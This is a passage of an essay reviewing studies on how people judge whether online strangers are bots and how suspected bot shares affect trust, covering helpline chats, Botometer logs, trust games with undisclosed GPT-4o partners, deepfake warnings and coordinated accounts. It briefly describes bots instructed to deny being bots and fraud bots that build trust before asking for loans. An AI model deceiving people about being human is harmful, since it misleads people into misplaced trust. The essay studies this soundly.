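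Participants also lost confidence in their ability to recognise bots, which fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Support for the strictest regulation of bots rose from 27% to 39%. People whose confidence fell furthest tended to move towards stricter rules, while changes in people's estimates of the share of bots didn't reliably predict changes in their policy views. This suggests that attitudes to regulation depend less on how common people think bots are than on how well they think they can recognise them, although both links were weak at best.

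People's estimates of the share of bots vary widely by platform. In *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, Kats and Sharif (2022) surveyed 297 people, mostly young Europeans. More than a third of those with accounts on Facebook, Instagram or Twitter thought that at least a quarter of accounts there were bots. About two thirds of LinkedIn users thought that fewer than 10% of accounts on that site were.

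Some of these people were estimating something other than the share of bots. When asked to define a bot, a fifth described a "fake" account without saying what controlled it, and 6% confused bots with other technology, such as the cookies that track people across websites. An estimate of 30% may therefore include human scammers and purchased followers.

No large recent poll seems to have asked people to estimate the share of bots online. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked American adults about AI content instead. 76% thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made something, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

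The "dead internet theory" is the most extreme belief about the share of bots online. It became known through a 2021 forum post claiming that bots and machine-written text had replaced most human activity online some years earlier, and that governments and companies were behind this. Many people now use the phrase more loosely, to mean that bots seem to be everywhere. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he had never taken the theory very seriously but that a lot of Twitter accounts now seemed to be run by language models. No measurement supports the claim that most people online are bots, but someone who has heard the phrase can use it to explain why a stranger's reply seems a bit flat.

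### A helpline with almost no bots

The clearest evidence that suspicion can grow without any bots comes from a crisis helpline. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with the Vandrevala Foundation's emergency helpline in India. Trained human counsellors handled all of them, and the foundation prohibited unsanctioned AI use. The researchers used a language model to search the conversations for clients who suspected they were talking to an AI.

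The study found 1,157 conversations, or 1.5%, in which people suspected that their counsellor was a bot. The monthly rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, although the share of bots among the counsellors stayed close to zero. Growing familiarity with AI is the obvious explanation, but the study can't rule out that the counsellors became busier over those ten months and so gave people more reasons for doubt.

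The most common trigger was a counsellor's failure to answer a question directly, at 18% of those the model identified. Repetitive replies accounted for 15%, impersonal ones for 13% and slow ones for 9%. All of these can happen when a counsellor handles several chats at once or follows a safety script. In the experiment with undisclosed AI teammates, people became suspicious of *quick* replies. Both reactions make some sense, since software answers instantly and a badly run service keeps people waiting. Together, though, they leave a human only a narrow range of reply speeds that won't look suspicious.

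In that experiment, participants called 27.6% of their human teammates AI when the researchers asked. On the helpline, where nobody asked, only 1.5% of clients raised the possibility. The settings are too different for a precise comparison, and some clients surely had doubts they didn't voice. Still, truth-default theory predicts a gap this large.

Some of the clients may have been partly right. Many conversations began with automated messages that gave disclaimers or asked about the client's problem. The helpline marked these messages as automated, but clients who asked about a bot early on could have meant them. The researchers didn't separate such cases, and about 39% of the suspicion arose in the first quarter of a conversation. A few counsellors may also have secretly used AI to draft replies. Because suspicion was so rare, a small error rate in the language model's labelling could account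 for much of the 0.8% in June, though a constant error rate couldn't explain the rise.

Counsellors reassured 975 of the suspicious clients, for example by telling them that they were talking to a person. Of these clients, 55% became less suspicious and another 28% moved on to other matters. In the other 182 conversations, the counsellor returned to the client's problem without addressing the question. Of these clients, 48% moved on, and the rest pressed the point, showed frustration or left. Counsellors may have been more likely to reassure clients who were easier to calm, which could explain part of the difference.

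A denial is very weak evidence that someone is human, because anyone can instruct a bot to claim that it is. Clients who believed their counsellor's denial were right because this helpline had hardly any bots. The same denial from a stranger on a dating site, where bots are more common, should not reassure anyone.

### A million private checks

Helpline clients who doubted that their counsellor was human could ask. Twitter users could look an account up on Botometer, a public tool that scored accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). The tool also played a part in the dispute over how many bots Twitter had. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed Botometer's query logs from September 2020 to June 2023.

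Researchers and developers had sent most of the queries in bulk. Elmas removed these and counted repeated queries by one requester about the same account only once a day. That left 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts. To see what was unusual about these accounts, Elmas compared them with others in a 1% sample of all public tweets:

| | Checked accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
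| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| Median number of tweets ever posted | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| At most 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Automatically generated name ending in a string of digits | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tweets mostly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

The accounts people checked for bots were mostly established and fairly active, with some audience but seldom a huge one. People checked new accounts less often than their numbers would suggest, and accounts with names like John95197683 barely more often, although popular jokes portray bots as brand-new accounts with such names.

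People also tended to check an account after it had been active. Checked accounts appeared in the 1% sample of tweets on 23.9% of the days when someone first checked them, compared with 16.5% of randomly chosen other days. The true gap is probably larger, since the sample misses 99% of tweets.

Accounts about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions were much more common among the accounts people checked with Botometer than among other accounts. Fans of Korean pop groups were much rarer, even though they post often, repeat themselves and hide their names, as people expect bots to do. People may suspect an account because of what it promotes. It may also be that Botometer's users, who were mostly interested in English-language accounts, seldom came across Korean pop fans.

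Sometimes many people suspected the same account at once. Elmas found 1,859 spikes, each defined as at least five people checking the same account on one day. There were on average 21 spikes a month until September 2021 and 75 a month after that. The largest was on 5 August 2022, when 217 people checked Elon Musk's account during a week when his legal claims about Twitter's bots dominated the news.

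In October 2022, Musk blamed a "bot attack" when his poll on a peace plan for Ukraine went against him. Later that month, a cluster of spikes appeared around Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts. Musk's accusation may have prompted thousands of strangers to suspect bots, but the only evidence for this link is the timing.

### When many people suspect the same account

Accounts that many people checked did look more like bots. The median bot score was 0.34 for accounts with a single check and 0.62 for the 530 accounts with 50 or more. By August 2026, Twitter had also suspended 22.3% of the accounts that ever had a spike, compared with about 12.9% of checked accounts in general. The difference remained after Elmas adjusted for bot score, followers, number of tweets and political content.

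A spike about doubles the odds that a checked account is bot-like. Of all checked accounts, 16.5% scored at least 0.8 on Botometer, the usual threshold for "bot-like", compared with 28.3% of those that had a spike. A single verdict by the imaginary judge raises the odds more, by a factor of 2.6. Most spikes occurred on accounts that scored below the threshold. On one day, for example, 36 people checked an academic whose score was 0.11.

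Across all checked accounts, the correlation between the number of checks and the score was only 0.05. One reason is that 85% of the accounts were checked only once, so the number of checks didn't vary among them. Elmas gives no scores for accounts that nobody checked, so we can't tell whether one person's suspicion is informative.

Botometer scores are flawed because the tool mislabels many humans as bots, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser showed in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. A high score may also have caused later checks, if the first person to see it posted a screenshot and others then looked up the account. Suspension is better evidence because Twitter decided it separately, but Twitter suspended accounts for abuse as well as for automation.

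Combining many weak judgements cancels out errors only if people make different errors, and Levine's work on lying suggests they may not. He found that observers tend to agree about whether a particular person seems honest, even when they are wrong. Almost everybody believes smooth liars and suspects honest people who are awkward. If bots and humans vary in the same way in how human they seem, five people may all take the same stiff writer for a bot, and combining their judgements would not correct the mistake.

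Elmas's results hint at this. Accounts that were mostly replying to others on the day of a spike had the lowest median score of any active group, 0.48, and Elmas suggests that when a crowd checks a combative account, it usually belongs to a human. Moderators have good reason to look at an account after a spike, but the spike itself is weak grounds for a ban.

### Calling opponents bots

Participants in the study by Kenny et al. generally leaned towards answering "human", but they became more willing to call a profile a bot the further its politics were from their own. Those who reported more experience with social media were worse at telling bots from humans.

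Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, tested whether people are more likely to suspect a bot behind tweets from the other political side, using several groups of about 500 Americans. In the first study, participants rated tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Democrats rated conservative tweets 4.4 on average, and Republicans rated them 3.8. For liberal tweets, the Republican average was 3.7 and the Democratic average was 3.2.

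In the second study, half of the tweets came from ordinary users and half from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as Americans online. The two parties' ratings of the same tweets differed by about 0.3 points, whether the source was Russian or ordinary. Ratings of Russian and ordinary tweets differed by about 1 point. Political bias was therefore real, but it affected the answers less than the tweets themselves did. (The researchers treat the Russian tweets as coming from bots. The agency employed people to write many of its posts, so this study shows that readers noticed something about the propaganda, which isn't the same as detecting automation.)

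The bias differs by party. Democrats rated conservative tweets as much more bot-like than liberal ones, while Republicans' ratings of the two barely differed. In an earlier experiment with 656 people, *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) also found that conservative profiles were harder to judge. Republicans tended to accept conservative bots as human, and Democrats tended to mistake conservative humans for bots.

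People's beliefs about the share of bots can be partisan. *Not our kind of crowd!*, which includes a survey of 452 Twitter users, finds that people tend to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents instead of seeing them as a threat to everyone. Someone who thinks that most bots support the other side in effect holds two estimates of that share, one for each side. This could be reasonable, because a bot campaign may well favour one side. But supporters of both parties assume this about each other, and they can't both be right about the same campaign.

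Some accusations have little to do with suspicion. Elmas cites work by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who studied public replies on Twitter that called another account a bot. People increasingly used these replies to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments. Public accusations are therefore a poor measure of what people believe, since the accuser may know that the other person is human. Private Botometer checks are a better measure because the other person never sees them, so they can't be used to win an argument.

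### Who gets mistaken for a bot

A false-alarm rate is an average over all humans, and some people are mistaken for bots far more often than others. If observers agree about who seems odd, a rate of 28% could mean that a minority of people face suspicion almost everywhere while most never do.

Kats and Sharif's participants judged 20 Twitter accounts. They missed 40% of the bots and wrongly flagged 23% of the non-bots, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a slight bias towards answering "human". Among the non-bots, they most often mistook parody accounts for bots. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical young user would correctly recognise a popular human account as not a bot 88% of the time, but a parody account only 64%. These figures are rough because the study included only two accounts of each type.

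In the evidence above, people also suspected their political opponents and people whose jobs require scripts, such as the helpline's counsellors. Others may be suspected because of how they write, and discussions of this problem often mention people who write formally or in a second language.

There is fairly good evidence that people who write formally are more likely to be suspected of being bots. In the experiment with AI teammates, participants took chatty wording as a sign of a human, so a human who wrote less casually was more likely to be accused. Russell and colleagues' non-experts took fancy words and a neutral tone in professional writers' work as signs of AI. Neither study was designed to compare formal and informal human writers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

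There is much less evidence about second-language writers. People usually cite a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which showed that software detectors often flagged essays by non-native writers of English. But people use different cues from software. Some of Kats and Sharif's participants treated spelling and grammar mistakes as a sign of a bot, which would have counted against many non-native writers in 2022. However, language models make fewer mistakes than people do, and someone who knows this may now see an error as a sign of a human.

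A second-language writer could arouse one reader's suspicion by making mistakes and another's by using a chatbot to correct them. These writers are plausibly mistaken for bots more often overall, but no study seems to have measured how often human readers make this error.

### Writing to seem human

People who expect suspicion can try to avoid it by changing how they write. Some say they have stopped using dashes or leave in the occasional typo. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested the effect of this pressure in a small experiment. Twenty-one people each wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available to help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. The notice didn't explain what such a tool looks for, and there was no penalty for using AI.

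Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which was "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had access to a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

The warned writers exchanged more messages with the chatbot than the unwarned writers did, and spent about two minutes longer on each text. A few wrote the whole text without using the chatbot, which Tabach reports no unwarned writer did. But most writers in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word. The two groups' texts were also similar in sentence length, vocabulary, contractions and use of words such as "I".

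This is weak evidence that a warning makes people sound more human. Tabach's test treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 texts by 21 people. Tabach also assigned writers to the two groups alternately, in order of arrival, rather than at random. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose this person's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, the warned group's figure falls to 52.1%. If they appeared about as often as the others, this figure is no longer clearly different from chance, even by Tabach's own test.

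In the clearest result, judges recognised the one person who had written everything without help. At most, the others wanted to avoid sounding like a machine, and they had little idea how. Writers who knew which cues readers use could do better for a while. But a cue helps readers only while it is more common among humans than bots, or the reverse, and bot operators can copy it with one line of instructions, as the researchers behind the AI teammates did.

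## What does a suspected share of bots do to trust?

Someone who thinks that many strangers are bots has a reason to trust all of them less, including the humans. How much less depends on what they expect the bots to do. In experiments, people usually trust a partner less when they know or suspect that this partner is a machine. Telling them only that some partners may be machines has a much smaller effect on average.

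### A trust game with bots in it

Economists often measure trust with a game. As *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes it, one player chooses how much money to send to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return.

Suppose a player can keep $1 or send it to a stranger, who then receives $3. A stranger who reciprocates returns $1.50. Humans do this 80% of the time and otherwise keep everything. The bots in this place are hostile and never return anything. If a share p of the strangers are bots, then:

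expected return on $1 = (1 − p) × 0.8 × $1.50 = $1.20 × (1 − p)

Sending $1 pays only if the sender gets back more than $1 on average, so bots must make up less than one sixth of the strangers, or about 17%. The average return is $1.14 with 5% bots and 84 cents with 30%.

The sender has to act on their own estimate of the share of bots. A sender who thought bots were hostile and made up 31.9% of social media accounts, the average estimate mentioned earlier, would keep the dollar. If the true share was 5%, the sender would give up an expected gain of 14 cents, and each human stranger would lose the $1.80 they would have kept on average.

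A player who can tell bots from humans doesn't have to treat everyone alike. The imaginary judge from the earlier examples should send to everyone if bots are under 7% of strangers, to nobody if they are over 35%, and only to strangers who seem human if the share is in between. For people who are as poor at spotting bots as the participants with undisclosed AI teammates, that middle range is only about 15% to 17.5%. Outside it, they should send to everyone or to nobody, depending on the share of bots.

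All of this assumes that the bots are hostile. If bots returned the money half the time, sending it would be profitable on average until they made up 44% of strangers. If they returned it at least two thirds of the time, sending would not lose money on average at any share of bots. If they were more reliable than humans, each additional bot would raise the average return from trusting a stranger.

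### When the bots are the better partners

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied bots of this last kind with 675 people. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could send two candidates a question and read their replies before either keeping the points or investing them in one of the two. Invested points tripled, and the chosen candidate returned the number they had decided on. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

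When all the candidates were human, they returned 12.3 points on average for the 10 invested, close to the $1.20 in the example. In other groups, half of the candidates were undisclosed bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave these bots personas and the rules but no strategy. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the humans in the same groups returned 11.4.

Selectors could have profited from this difference but mostly didn't. When they invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, which was not reliably different from half. Yet the bots were easy to recognise, because their messages were about two and a half times as long. Always choosing the longer reply would have picked the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, according to *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a longer account that adds a third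 experiment. Even in the second half of the game, selectors picked that candidate in only 63% of rounds.

Selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity. In the first round, they expected humans to return 11.8 points, close to the actual 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7, but humans returned only 9.7, slightly less than the selectors had invested. Selectors also expected far too little from the bots. Someone who can't tell two groups apart learns only roughly what the groups do on average and applies that to everyone. If the bots had been stingy, people would presumably have blamed humans for it, but the researchers didn't test this.

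In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones. Selectors who saw the icons avoided bots at first, choosing humans in 59% of their investments in the first two rounds. On average, they expected slightly but not reliably more money from bots than from humans, so lower expected earnings don't explain this choice. In the last five rounds, they chose humans in only 42% of their investments. By the end, they expected 18.2 points from bots, which was still a little too low, and they still overestimated humans.

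The third experiment lasted 18 rounds. With icons, selectors shifted from choosing humans to choosing bots. Without icons, selectors increasingly kept their points, especially those with the least accurate expectations. The decline was modest, and they still invested in about 91% of rounds in the second half. But they became less willing to trust strangers even though the population was more trustworthy than an all-human one.

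GPT-4o's generosity was its default behaviour under neutral instructions. A fraudster would give a bot different instructions, so these experiments don't show that real undisclosed bots are trustworthy.

### Mixed company

Trust can also fall when nobody has behaved badly. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine choosing a host on Airbnb, the home-rental site, and to rate how trustworthy ten hosts seemed from their profiles. Real hosts had written every profile. The researchers told one group this and told another that an AI system had generated all of them. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64 out of 100.

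The result changed when the researchers told new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they tended to trust the host. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

A third experiment tested it with 30 other profiles. The researchers had found in advance which of them people thought sounded like AI and which sounded human. Their estimates give these average trust ratings:

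| What participants were told | AI-sounding profiles | Human-sounding profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote them all | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| AI wrote some, no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| AI wrote some, and participants guessed which before rating | 66.2 | 69.4 |

In the second and third rows, the average trust rating across all profiles is almost the same as in the first. Participants didn't trust hosts less overall, but they trusted those with AI-sounding profiles less relative to the others, even though these hosts had written their own profiles. Only participants who had to guess the source of each profile gave clearly lower ratings on average. The effect without labels was also the weakest, and it was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' two models.

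So trust doesn't necessarily fall steadily as the share of AI rises. It was the same at 0% and 100%, and the penalty appeared in between, where the source of a profile could distinguish one host from another. These experiments didn't tell participants a specific share in between, such as 10% or 60%, so we don't know how trust changes across that range. The equal ratings at 0% and 100% may also partly reflect how people use rating scales, since someone who sees only AI profiles may rate each host relative to the others.

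These profiles also differ from bots because a human would still be hosting. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), other researchers have found a similar loss of trust in chats, online dating and email. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) did not find this effect for text messages, so it may depend on the kind of message.

### Known machines and possible machines

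People in the Airbnb experiments risked nothing by trusting a host. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) used games with real money in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five standard games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of the other player. That player still received the money, so nobody could justify being selfish by saying that machines don't need cash.

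People were less generous and less cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. In the trust game, 62% sent money when ChatGPT made the partner's decision, compared with 74% when a human did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. In a game where players tried to pick the same planet out of five, fewer chose the most popular one. People also offered less when splitting a sum of money.

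Some of this distrust was reasonable. ChatGPT often trusted others in the trust game but tended to return little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, it always cooperated, so it deserved more confidence than people gave it.

The result changed when players could secretly hand their decisions to ChatGPT. They did so 41% of the time. Their partners expected this but behaved as if they were dealing with a human. Dvorak and colleagues combined each person's choices into an index of how much they benefited the players. The index was 0.69 with a known human, 0.65 with a known AI and 0.71 with a partner who could be either. If people had behaved according to the true share of AI decisions, the last figure would have been about 0.67, the weighted average of the first two.

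This need not contradict the Airbnb results, where suspicion was enough to lower trust, because Dvorak and colleagues' players saw no messages from their partners, so nothing made any particular partner seem like a machine. In the Airbnb experiment without labels, average trust didn't fall either. Both results suggest that a general belief that some partners are machines has little effect on trust until people have a specific partner to suspect, as truth-default theory would predict.

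Not everyone expects machines to be hostile, as the bots in the trust game were. Schneier, in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes an experiment in which people played a number-guessing contest for money against humans and against language models. The players expected the models to be rational and cooperative. People may therefore be cooler towards a machine, as Jiang and colleagues' selectors were at first, even when they don't expect it to cheat them.

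People can also value the same message less once they attribute it to AI. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the more AI help readers were told an email had involved, the less they trusted it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to destroy the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task, and they punished heavier use more. People who only claimed not to have used a model also drew more punishment than people who actually hadn't. An honest person who works without a model can therefore lose earnings because others who make the same claim might be lying.

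### Warnings that make people doubt everything

A platform worried about bots may warn users that some accounts are fake. The warning might lead users to look more closely and notice real differences, which would raise their sensitivity, or it might only lower their criterion for calling an account fake.

Consider the imaginary judge again, with a d′ of 1.2 and no leaning. The table shows what a warning would do in each case:

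| | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 73% | 28% |
| Warning raises d′ to 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Warning only lowers the criterion to −0.6 | 88% | 50% |

A study that tested only bots would rate the last warning as the best, although it would put half of all humans under suspicion.

The evidence on deepfakes mostly suggests this kind of blanket distrust, not a better ability to tell real from fake. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that warning labels don't help people look more closely and see a video's irregularities for themselves. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them disbelieve genuine political videos without helping them spot fake ones. One study in the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* linked deepfakes with mistrust of news on social media, and another found that seeing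 deepfakes of public figures changed how people viewed real information about those figures.

A warning can weaken a video's influence without making people more likely to call it fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants in three experiments watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A general warning that deepfakes exist didn't make them more likely to say that this video was one, but it did make them less likely to think the person was guilty. This was an improvement because the video was fake. But the warning contained no information about this particular video, so there is little reason to expect a different effect on a genuine confession.

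A specific warning that the video was a deepfake worked better, but even people who believed the warning were influenced by the confession. Someone who learns that a friendly stranger was a bot may similarly keep some of the impressions the bot created.

These experiments used videos, and a general warning about bots might work differently in conversation, where people can ask questions. The study of 21 women mentioned earlier suggested that a warning could help people tell bots from humans in chat, but it was far too small to be conclusive.

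### The liar's dividend

If people believe fakes are common, a person caught doing something wrong can claim the evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to define the dividend as the probability people assign to a genuine recording being fake.

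Suppose viewers judge recordings as well as the imaginary judge judges strangers, and a genuine recording strikes them as real. They should still give it a 2% chance of being fake if they believe that 5% of such recordings are fake, and a 27% chance if they believe that half are. The politician in the recording therefore benefits when viewers believe fakes are more common, even without persuading anyone that this recording has a flaw.

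*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with 15,287 American adults, that tested whether calling true stories false works for politicians. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal in which a politician had said something embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician said the story was false. One version of the response stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

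Both versions worked against written reports. In the two experiments that used text and video, support for the politician rose by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first of these, 44% of readers opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a claim of misinformation. These claims also worked better than an apology.

The claims mostly failed against video. Stressing uncertainty had no significant effect in either experiment. Blaming opponents had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Far more participants had heard of deepfakes by then, which may have helped, but the experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. Schiff and colleagues generally found no loss of trust in the media, so false claims of "fake news" didn't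 seem to damage trust more widely, at least in the short run.

These results support a liar's dividend, but they only partly fit the Bayesian account. If the claims worked by making people think the story was probably fake, belief in the scandal should have fallen, but the results on belief were mixed. Claiming misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial, but if the two work about equally well, much of the benefit may come simply from denying the story. The experiments didn't vary how common participants thought fakes were. The reassuring results for video may no longer hold, because they date from 2021 and 2022, when convincing fakes were much harder to make.

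Someone criticized by real people can use the same tactic by saying the critics are bots, as Musk did when his poll on Ukraine went against him. Schiff and colleagues tested claims about stories and videos, so we don't know how much a person gains by calling critics bots.

### Do people learn to judge partners by what they do?

A more optimistic view is that the distrust in these experiments comes from unfamiliarity. If so, people who deal with machines often enough will stop caring whether a partner is human and respond to how it behaves.

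Trusting a stranger is easier when the two deal repeatedly. If the player in the earlier trust game with hostile bots can deal with the same stranger ten times, and the 80% of humans who reciprocate always do so, the player can send $1 and stop if it doesn't come back. A bad partner then costs $1, while a good one earns the player $5 over the ten rounds. Sending the first dollar pays on average until bots make up 79% of strangers, compared with 17% when they deal only once.

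Several experiments support the view that conduct matters. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people played repeatedly with a preprogrammed partner that they believed was either a bot or a human. In both cases, a partner that copied their previous move more than doubled the odds that they would cooperate, compared with one that moved at random. A partner that always defected cut the odds by nearly half. The effects carried over to later games with humans. Hostile bots could therefore damage trust between people even if everyone recognised the bots.

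*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise found that people's cooperation depended on how their group behaved, not on whether its members were labelled human or AI. But players saw only the results for the group as a whole, not what each member had done, so they had little opportunity to treat bots and humans differently.

In another experiment, reported in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, 128 people shared resources in networks that included bots. Labelling the bots made no significant difference to the group's wealth or satisfaction. Average wealth was about 9% higher when bots that reciprocated were labelled, but the margin of error runs from about 10% lower to about 27% higher. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss from labelling.

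The best evidence for adaptation is Jiang and colleagues' finding that selectors came to prefer labelled bots within ten rounds. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, found no such adaptation over a much longer game. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a learning algorithm, and misinformed half of them about which it was. Throughout the game, people cooperated less with partners they believed to be bots. They cooperated with the algorithm about ten percentage points less when told it was a bot than when told it was human. Another 190 participants read beforehand that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

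The two games gave people very different chances to learn. Jiang and colleagues' selectors could compare bots and humans side by side, and the bots returned far more money. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' participants had only one partner, so they had no comparison. When they defected, the algorithm lowered its target payoff and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, and this happened more when it had disclosed that it was a bot. A participant who was wary at first could therefore end up with a worse partner, which would seem to justify the wariness.

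Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people react much better to it. Nearly half of Dvorak and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT, and they reacted about as badly to it as the rest. Opinion within a group may also matter, since *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* links trust to what people think others regard as proper.

People can therefore adapt when they know which partners are bots or when they deal with the same partner repeatedly. Neither condition holds when bots are undisclosed and people meet each one only once, and the selectors in Jiang and colleagues' study did badly in that situation.

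Even repeated dealings help only if how a partner behaves when little is at stake predicts how it will behave when more is. In the ten-round game, a bot that returned the money nine times and kept it the tenth would still leave the player $3.50 ahead. To profit, a fraudster has to raise the stakes after winning someone's trust, for example by chatting pleasantly for weeks before asking for a loan. Software can do this with thousands of people at once.

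## What can a conversation or a crowd still show when many voices may be bots?

Readers can sometimes learn from what a stranger writes even if they can't tell whether it's a bot. How much depends on what they use the reply for. Suppose the person with the leaking dishwasher now has several replies. One account says its own machine leaked from the same corner until it got a new door seal. Another says most people on the forum regret buying this brand. A third says that if water appears only while the machine drains, the drain hose is the likely cause, and suggests running a drain cycle and looking underneath.

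The first account acts as a witness, reporting that the door seal fixed its dishwasher. If a bot wrote the reply, that repair never happened, because a bot has no dishwasher, and the poster can't discover this from the reply itself. The second reply relies on the forum as a sample of opinion. Bots that all take the same side distort that sample, as they do in contaminated surveys, even when each of them says something sensible. The third account offers an argument that the poster can test with a torch and a drain cycle, and the test works equally well whether a person or a bot suggested it.

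Hidden bots therefore do the least damage to arguments, but they still do some, because most arguments rest on facts that readers take on trust. A bot operator can also post good arguments for only one side, and a reader who checks them all may still reach the wrong conclusion because nobody posted the objections.

### Ten accounts and one operator

Suppose ten accounts endorse a claim. Each belongs to a human who decides independently and is 60% likely to endorse a true claim and 40% likely to endorse a false one. A single endorsement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. But the ratios of independent endorsements multiply, so ten endorsements have a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, it is now 98% likely to be true.

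Now add a 1% chance that one operator runs all ten accounts and would have them endorse the claim whether or not it was true. The ratio becomes:

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6^10) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4^10) ≈ 1.6

When all ten accounts endorse the claim, a 1% chance that a single operator runs them lowers the probability that the claim is true from 98% to 61%. This small chance matters so much because ten independent people rarely agree completely. They would all endorse a true claim about six times in 1,000 and a false one about once in 10,000, while the operator's accounts always agree. Unanimous endorsement therefore raises the probability of a single operator from 1% to about 77%.

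On average, only 1% of the accounts in this example are bots. A much larger share does less harm if each account's chance of being a bot is independent of the others:

| Who might be behind the ten accounts | Average share of bots | Odds the endorsements give the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent humans | 0% | 58 to 1 |
| Each account has a 20% chance of being a bot that answers at random | 20% | 25 to 1 |
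| Each has a 50% chance of being a bot that answers at random | 50% | 7 to 1 |
| Each has a 50% chance of being a bot that always endorses the claim | 50% | 3.8 to 1 |
| A 1% chance that one operator runs all ten | 1% | 1.6 to 1 |

People need to know the share of bots to judge a single stranger, but to judge a crowd they need to know above all whether its members are independent of one another.

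Adding more accounts doesn't solve the problem. If the chance that one operator runs all the accounts stays at 1%, the evidence is strongest with five unanimous accounts, at 4.3 to 1, and twenty unanimous accounts provide almost no evidence. Three friends who each made up their own mind give odds of 3.4 to 1, more than twice the odds from the ten strangers. Disagreement can strengthen the evidence. If nine accounts endorse the claim and one objects, and the operator's accounts never object, then the accounts must be independent and the odds are about 26 to 1. That assumption fails once an operator realizes this and tells one account to object.

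The figure of 58 to 1 is optimistic for a real forum even without bots, because people copy each other and read the same articles. But a hundred people who have read the same article usually still differ in what else they know, whereas an operator can make a hundred accounts agree on anything.

### Fakes and the information in a signal

Philosophers have worked out much of this for faked videos. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that fakes reduce how much information videos carry, including genuine ones. He relies on Brian Skyrms's account of information, which *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) sets out step by step. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The amount of information depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio in Bayes'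 rule.

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes that have the coloured bands of venomous coral snakes. A predator learns less from the bands where king snakes are common, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. Bots can make online reviews less informative in the same way. Suppose a report of food poisoning appears for 20% of restaurants with dirty kitchens and 1% of those with clean ones, so it is 20 times as likely for a dirty kitchen. If bots then post such reports for a random tenth of all restaurants, the figures become 28% and about 11%, and a report is only about 2.6 times as likely for a dirty kitchen. Readers who can't tell the bots from honest customers now learn much less from a report, even though the honest customers write the same things as before.

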